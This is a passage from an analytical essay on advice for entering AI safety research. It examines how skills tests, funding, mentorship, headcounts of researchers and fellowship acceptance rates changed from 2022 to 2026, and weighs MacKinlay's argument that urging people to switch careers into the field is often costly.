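Mukobi's warning about support applies to part of this story, but a study group would not have prevented the war. The excess of reading is a bigger problem for the guides' advice, because the course was the only thing Hobbhahn told everyone to do.

### What employers want now that AI writes code

Mukobi had changed his advice considerably by July 2024. He warned against studying too much and recommended taking one or two classes before starting small research projects with a mentor or good collaborators. For people who already knew some coding and mathematics, he suggested a 12-hour introduction to neural networks and language models. He advised anyone replicating papers to stick to the key results. He expected machine learning engineering skills to matter less as AI got better at writing code. He cited a friend who had not studied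 computer science but got into MATS in 2023 because of good ideas about AI risk, and did very well there with GPT-4 writing most of the code.

Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) moves beginners on even faster. It assumes basic Python and some machine learning. Readers spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, using language models throughout. Under Mukobi's original scheme, they would have started their own experiments after 600 to 1,200 hours. Some of the difference comes from the subject, since Nanda considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because experiments need few resources and produce results quickly.

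Mentors' tests have changed too. Applicants for a place with Nanda at MATS in 2025 spent about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice and wrote up what they had learned, according to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026), a successful applicant describes two tests of about an hour and a half each. One was a coding test, mostly on writing good evaluations of a language model's output, with an AI assistant provided. In the other, applicants came up with hypotheses about a fictional AI scenario and decided which to follow up first. The applicant had no machine learning experience on their CV and did poorly on the coding test, but had three research papers in other subjects. MATS placed them with OpenAI's safety team.

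There is some evidence that conventional coding tests were a poor guide to later performance. An unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026) found that, across three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. Mentors rated only the people they had admitted, so the result is weak evidence of how rejected applicants would have done. MATS still uses a coding assessment on its empirical track, and its application page allows three to five hours for it.

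Employers still want engineers, but they want experienced ones. In his summary of an interview with Rohin Shah, Robert Wiblin writes that adding safety features to Google's Gemini models means working around hundreds of interacting constraints, which has raised demand for software engineers relative to machine learning researchers. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and reported that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones. Senior engineers could tell when generated code was badly designed, while junior engineers often accepted it and built tangled code that somebody had to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people with research taste who could direct AI systems, but they still mostly wanted researchers who could run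 experiments quickly.

So the contributor's job, which Rogers-Smith and Mukobi had presented as more accessible, is the most exposed to automation. A finished replication is also weaker evidence of skill when an AI may have written most of it. Rogers-Smith had already advised people to publish their code and a post about what they learned, and the post may now be more useful than the code. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reported that hiring managers still strongly urged applicants to work in public, including by building things with AI and showing them off.

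It is less clear how a beginner learns to recognise bad code without first writing a lot of it. Nanda still has beginners build a simple transformer from scratch in their first month, much as Mukobi did at Level 5.

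## Finding money, mentors and jobs in a small field

Several hundred hours of study left newcomers less time to earn money, so the guides ended by telling readers to apply for funding. In *AI safety starter pack*, Hobbhahn advises anyone who wants to contribute seriously to a project to "have a low bar for applying", since even a rejection provides feedback. In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith writes, "People don't apply for funding enough." He answers the usual excuses by saying that applicants don't need to be doing valuable alignment research already, that students are prime candidates because money is likely to be especially useful to them, and that an honest applicant who is turned down probably won't suffer for it later.

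Rogers-Smith's default was the Long-Term Future Fund, which took applications all year, answered quickly, and had a form that took an hour or two. He thought people could ask it to fund time to study machine learning or alignment, research assistant work, tutoring, a coding bootcamp, a degree, or the fees for PhD applications. They could also ask for a therapist, a productivity coach, a better chair, or enough money to get out of teaching. The list doesn't show how often the fund agreed to such requests. Applicants without a track record would do better, he added, with a reference from someone the funder respected, which is easier to get for people who already know the field. Failing that, they could first do a small alignment project and post it on LessWrong.

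FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a major donor to effective altruist causes, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The staff of its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. None of the six funding sources Rogers-Smith had listed belonged to FTX, so his readers could still apply to all of them, but they were presumably now competing with people who had lost FTX grants. The collapse also undercut the common assumption that year that effective altruist funding would keep rising.

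### The shortage of mentors

Both money and mentors were in short supply. Rogers-Smith called alignment "heavily mentorship-constrained", and conceptual research especially so. He thought most good mentors worked outside alignment, so he advised people early in their careers to go wherever they would learn fastest and specialise later.

Hobbhahn tried to find more mentors inside the field. In June 2022 he had started a small scheme to match mentors with mentees, funded by a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and he opened it to everyone on 23 November in *Announcing AI safety Mentors and Mentees* (2022). Even a PhD student could be a mentor, given a decent overview of the field and half an hour a week to spare. The mentee, usually a master's or PhD student in a technical subject, would read for three to five months, meet the mentor about every two weeks, and finish with a small project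 such as a summary of a favourite paper.

The pilot had five mentors and 10 to 15 mentees, three of whom had finished or nearly finished when Hobbhahn wrote it up. Those three had each put in 50 to 100 hours. They estimated that the scheme had raised their chance of going deeper into AI safety by 15, 20 and 30 percentage points, and had saved them zero, three and ten months. Hobbhahn had said that ten points or three months would justify the 5 to 15 hours a mentor might spend on each person, so the scheme did well on these figures. But the estimates are three people's guesses about what they would have done otherwise, and all three had received money as well as advice. Three of the five mentors thought the scheme had been worth their time, and two were unsure.

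Most participants in the pilot had been paid, at a default rate of $30 an hour. Hobbhahn now made the scheme unpaid except for people who needed support. He said payment had led some mentees to overstate how many hours they could commit, though the timing, 12 days after FTX's bankruptcy, suggests that the two were connected. He also admitted that mentors and mentees had mostly found each other through personal connections, which he thought unfair.

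Hobbhahn expected mentorship to remain the bottleneck, and AI Safety Quest and Sci.STEPS, which organised a later scheme, agreed. They wrote that bootcamps and research programmes had multiplied along with interest in the field, while mentorship "has failed to keep pace". There is little evidence of what Hobbhahn's own scheme produced. Wache's *AI Safety Mentors and Mentees Program*, a LessWrong tag page, describes the scheme and collects posts tagged with it, including research by Fabien Roger on finding out what language models know, but the tag doesn't prove that the scheme led to the research.

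### Counting the researchers

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022), published that September, was the most careful attempt to estimate how many people could have been mentors. McAleese listed the organisations working to reduce existential risk from AI and estimated how many full-time researchers each had, counting two half-time researchers as one. He preferred staff web pages where they existed. Otherwise he asked people at the organisation, counted the names on its safety publications, or looked at LinkedIn.

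McAleese estimated that there were 277 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558, and 86 non-technical ones, mostly in governance and policy, with a range of 41 to 203. The ranges are wide because he added up all the lower bounds and then all the upper bounds. The true number could be near either end only if almost every guess was wrong in the same direction. The choice of whom to include probably matters more. One commenter thought the non-technical figure should be about 55, because several of the policy institutes on the list did mostly other work.

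The largest technical entry was "Other", with 80 people. McAleese compiled it by going through six months of Alignment Forum authors. It included independent researchers such as Wentworth, participants in SERI MATS and Refine, and students such as Hobbhahn. The count therefore already included some of the newcomers the guides were meant for, and at least one person who wrote a guide.

McAleese also estimated that the number of technical researchers had grown by about 28% a year since 2000, doubling in a little under every three years. He had no headcounts for earlier years, so he assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero in its founding year to its size in 2022. His estimate therefore depends heavily on when organisations started. Nine of the 18 entries in his table of founding years date from 2021 or 2022, but most of these new employers were tiny, and together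 they had only 69 of the table's 237 researchers.

The thousandfold increase that Hobbhahn thought the problem deserved would mean 277,000 technical researchers, and the field would take 28 years to get there growing at 28% a year. The multiplier makes sense as encouragement to someone who fears there is no place for them, but it is a misleading guide to their chances of a job because it describes how many people ought to be working on the problem, not how many anyone was ready to employ. McAleese later suggested, using rough figures for past projects from ChatGPT, that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on major technical problems.

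### The count three years later

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) repeated the exercise and found 604 technical and about 500 non-technical staff. His old model had predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, so the field had apparently grown faster than he forecast.

But the new count covers more organisations than the old one, which could account for much of the difference. McAleese also now assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, which inflates the figures for earlier years. The new data put more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, where the old data had fewer than 50. When someone who had been in the field in 2015 recalled at most 30 people, against about 50 in the data, McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high. The assumption also lowers the estimated growth rate, which is 21% a year in the new data. Comparing the two headline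 counts gives about 30%.

The present-day figure is more likely to be too low than too high. One reader pointed out that each revision had added people who had already been working on safety for years, and calculated that if the pattern held, the true total would be 50% to 100% higher. Others were surprised by how few safety researchers McAleese had found at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he accepted that he might be undercounting there. But one organisation was listed twice, and he thought he had probably credited some others with too many safety staff.

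Non-technical work seems to have grown faster, from 86 people to 500. Some of that growth must come from a broader count, but McAleese also found more than 300 researchers using the "AI governance" label on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022. The guides had paid little attention to this part of the field. No comparable count seems to exist for 2026.

### What applicants met later

Programmes also grew, but the number of applicants grew much faster. SERI MATS first took open applications in summer 2022 and accepted 33% of applicants. A commenter on McAleese's first count put that round at about six mentors and 31 fellows, which would mean roughly 90 applicants. AGI Safety Fundamentals had offered places to about three-quarters of its applicants. A reader of the guides who applied to several programmes that year had a fair chance of getting into one.

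By summer 2025 the MATS acceptance rate had fallen to 4.3% of all applicants, and about 7% of those who completed every stage. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 2,203 applications and 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. That is about four times as many places as in 2022 and more than 20 times as many applicants.

In 2026, well over half of the applicants were out of the process before any mentor considered them. A language model screened the first forms and turned away about one applicant in ten. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria, which removed another 1,187 people, the largest cut at any stage. On the empirical track, research skills made up half the score and technical skills 35%. Only 804 people got as far as applying to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them.

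Applying had also become more time-consuming. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on a MATS application that did not lead to an offer. The general form took four hours, the applications to individual mentors 13, a coding test two and a work test three. Rogers-Smith had argued for applying readily partly because the form took an hour or two. However, yeedrag found that much of the MATS form could be reused, since most fellowships ask similar questions.

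Other programmes are about as selective. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, says it accepts around 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%. It still urges people to apply despite the low odds. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reports that each fellowship turns away hundreds of people, and sometimes thousands. Its author collected rejection letters and wrote templates for better ones, which would point people towards other ways to improve their skills. Such letters would make Hobbhahn's remark about the value of rejections more accurate, because applicants learn very little from a bare refusal.

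Newcomers now have more places to apply. More than 200 people have gone through Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. MATS (2026) now runs three rounds a year, pays fellows $5,000 a month plus housing and meals, and has added a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow.

Hobbhahn's starter pack suggested that newcomers might have to create their own positions, and he later did so. He took part in MATS and became chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. In September 2023 he argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that a lot of talent was going unused because existing organisations were not growing fast enough to absorb it.

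### The case against telling people to switch

In the October forum post *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, MacKinlay (2025) questioned whether career advisers should be encouraging so many people to try to move into AI safety. He imagines Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-30s who gives about a tenth of her income to charity and has saved enough to spend six months looking for an AI safety job. If she fails, she will have lost $25,000 that she could have donated to the field instead.

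Whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on her chance of an offer from each application. She breaks even when that chance equals (yearly cost of searching × discount rate) ÷ (suitable openings per year × how much more she values a year in the new job than in the old one). The new job's value includes the good she expects to do in it, minus any pay cut. The discount rate is how much less she values a benefit for each year it is delayed, and someone who expects AI to change everything in about three years might use a third. How long her savings would last doesn't affect the break-even chance, only how much she stands to gain or lose.

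Suppose that searching costs her $50,000 a year, 24 suitable jobs come up each year, and she values the new job at $30,000 a year more than the old one. With a discount rate of a third, she breaks even if each application has a 2.3% chance of success. That gives her about a 24% chance of finding a job within six months, so she could be right to try even though she would fail about three times out of four. The calculation overstates her chances because it treats applications as independent, whereas one employer's reason for rejecting her will often apply at the next place too.

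MacKinlay then asks how many Alices the field should want, assuming that the number of jobs is fixed and employers always pick the best candidates. Each extra applicant means one more failed attempt, but having more applicants also leads to better hires. How much better depends on how widely candidates differ.

If most candidates are fairly similar, each doubling of the pool improves the average hire by the same amount. Going from 10,000 applicants to 20,000 then helps no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000, but adds ten times as many unsuccessful applicants. If a few candidates are vastly more valuable than the rest, each doubling raises the value of the average hire by a fixed percentage, and a very large pool can be worth the disappointment. MacKinlay writes that "we simply don't know which world we're in", because nobody has measured how widely candidates differ.

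Even when talent is rare enough to justify a large pool of applicants, people may have reason to keep applying after the field stops benefiting. In one of MacKinlay's examples, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but people would keep applying until there were more than 178,000. The inputs are invented, so the example shows only that the gap can be large. The practical advice is sounder. Alice should apply for a few jobs before leaving hers, and if she applies for a career-change grant and is rejected, she should stay where she is. Employers should publish how many people they reject at each stage, as MATS has since done.

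People who want recruitment to continue can object that the number of jobs isn't fixed. Hobbhahn created jobs for others when he started Apollo, and he didn't take one from another candidate. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 now work on AI safety and that about 10% have founded organisations in the field. These figures cover only people MATS accepted, so they are little evidence of what happened to the applicants it rejected. Several fellowships have also left places empty because they had too few good applicants, which is evidence against the idea that the field already has all the candidates it can use.

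The field's small size is another argument for recruiting. Even if McAleese missed half the people in it, there would be only about 2,200, and someone who replied to him thought having too few would be much worse than having too many. But fellowships were on course to turn out perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026 alone. If the field grows by 20% to 30% a year from the 1,100 people McAleese counted, that is 220 to 330 new jobs. Some fellows attend more than one programme and others go back to a degree, so competition is less severe than these figures suggest, but it is still severe. More beginners will not relieve the shortage of people senior enough to supervise them.

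A larger pool may not even give employers better people. Someone who hires for Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, argued on the site that the quality of MATS participants had been falling for several rounds because the programme now attracted people who wanted well-paid machine learning jobs and had thought little about the risks. MATS replied that technical test scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved. Both could be right, since they were looking for different qualities, but MacKinlay's model assumes that employers can always tell who is best.

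MacKinlay's objection matters much less for students, who were most of the guides' audience. A student who spends a summer on machine learning and is then rejected by MATS has lost a summer but can still use the skills. The engineer with three children who told the LessWrong team that starting again made no sense would lose far more from a failed attempt. The guides' advice to apply readily was never much use to someone in that position without an estimate of the odds.
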